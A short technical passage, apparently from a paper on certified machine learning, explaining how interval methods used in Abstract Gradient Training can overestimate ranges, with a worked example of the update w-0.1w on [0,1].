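Other tools certify individual training runs. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) draws on Abstract Gradient Training, which carries guaranteed bounds through training, mostly with interval methods. These methods replace each number with a range certain to contain it, and the range can widen even when the runs converge. For example, the update $w-0.1w$ maps $[0,1]$ to $[0,0.9]$, but basic interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $w$ as unrelated and returns $[-0.1,1]$. The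 width grows by a factor of 1.1, the same as in the worst-case bound for nonconvex losses with $\eta\beta=0.1$.
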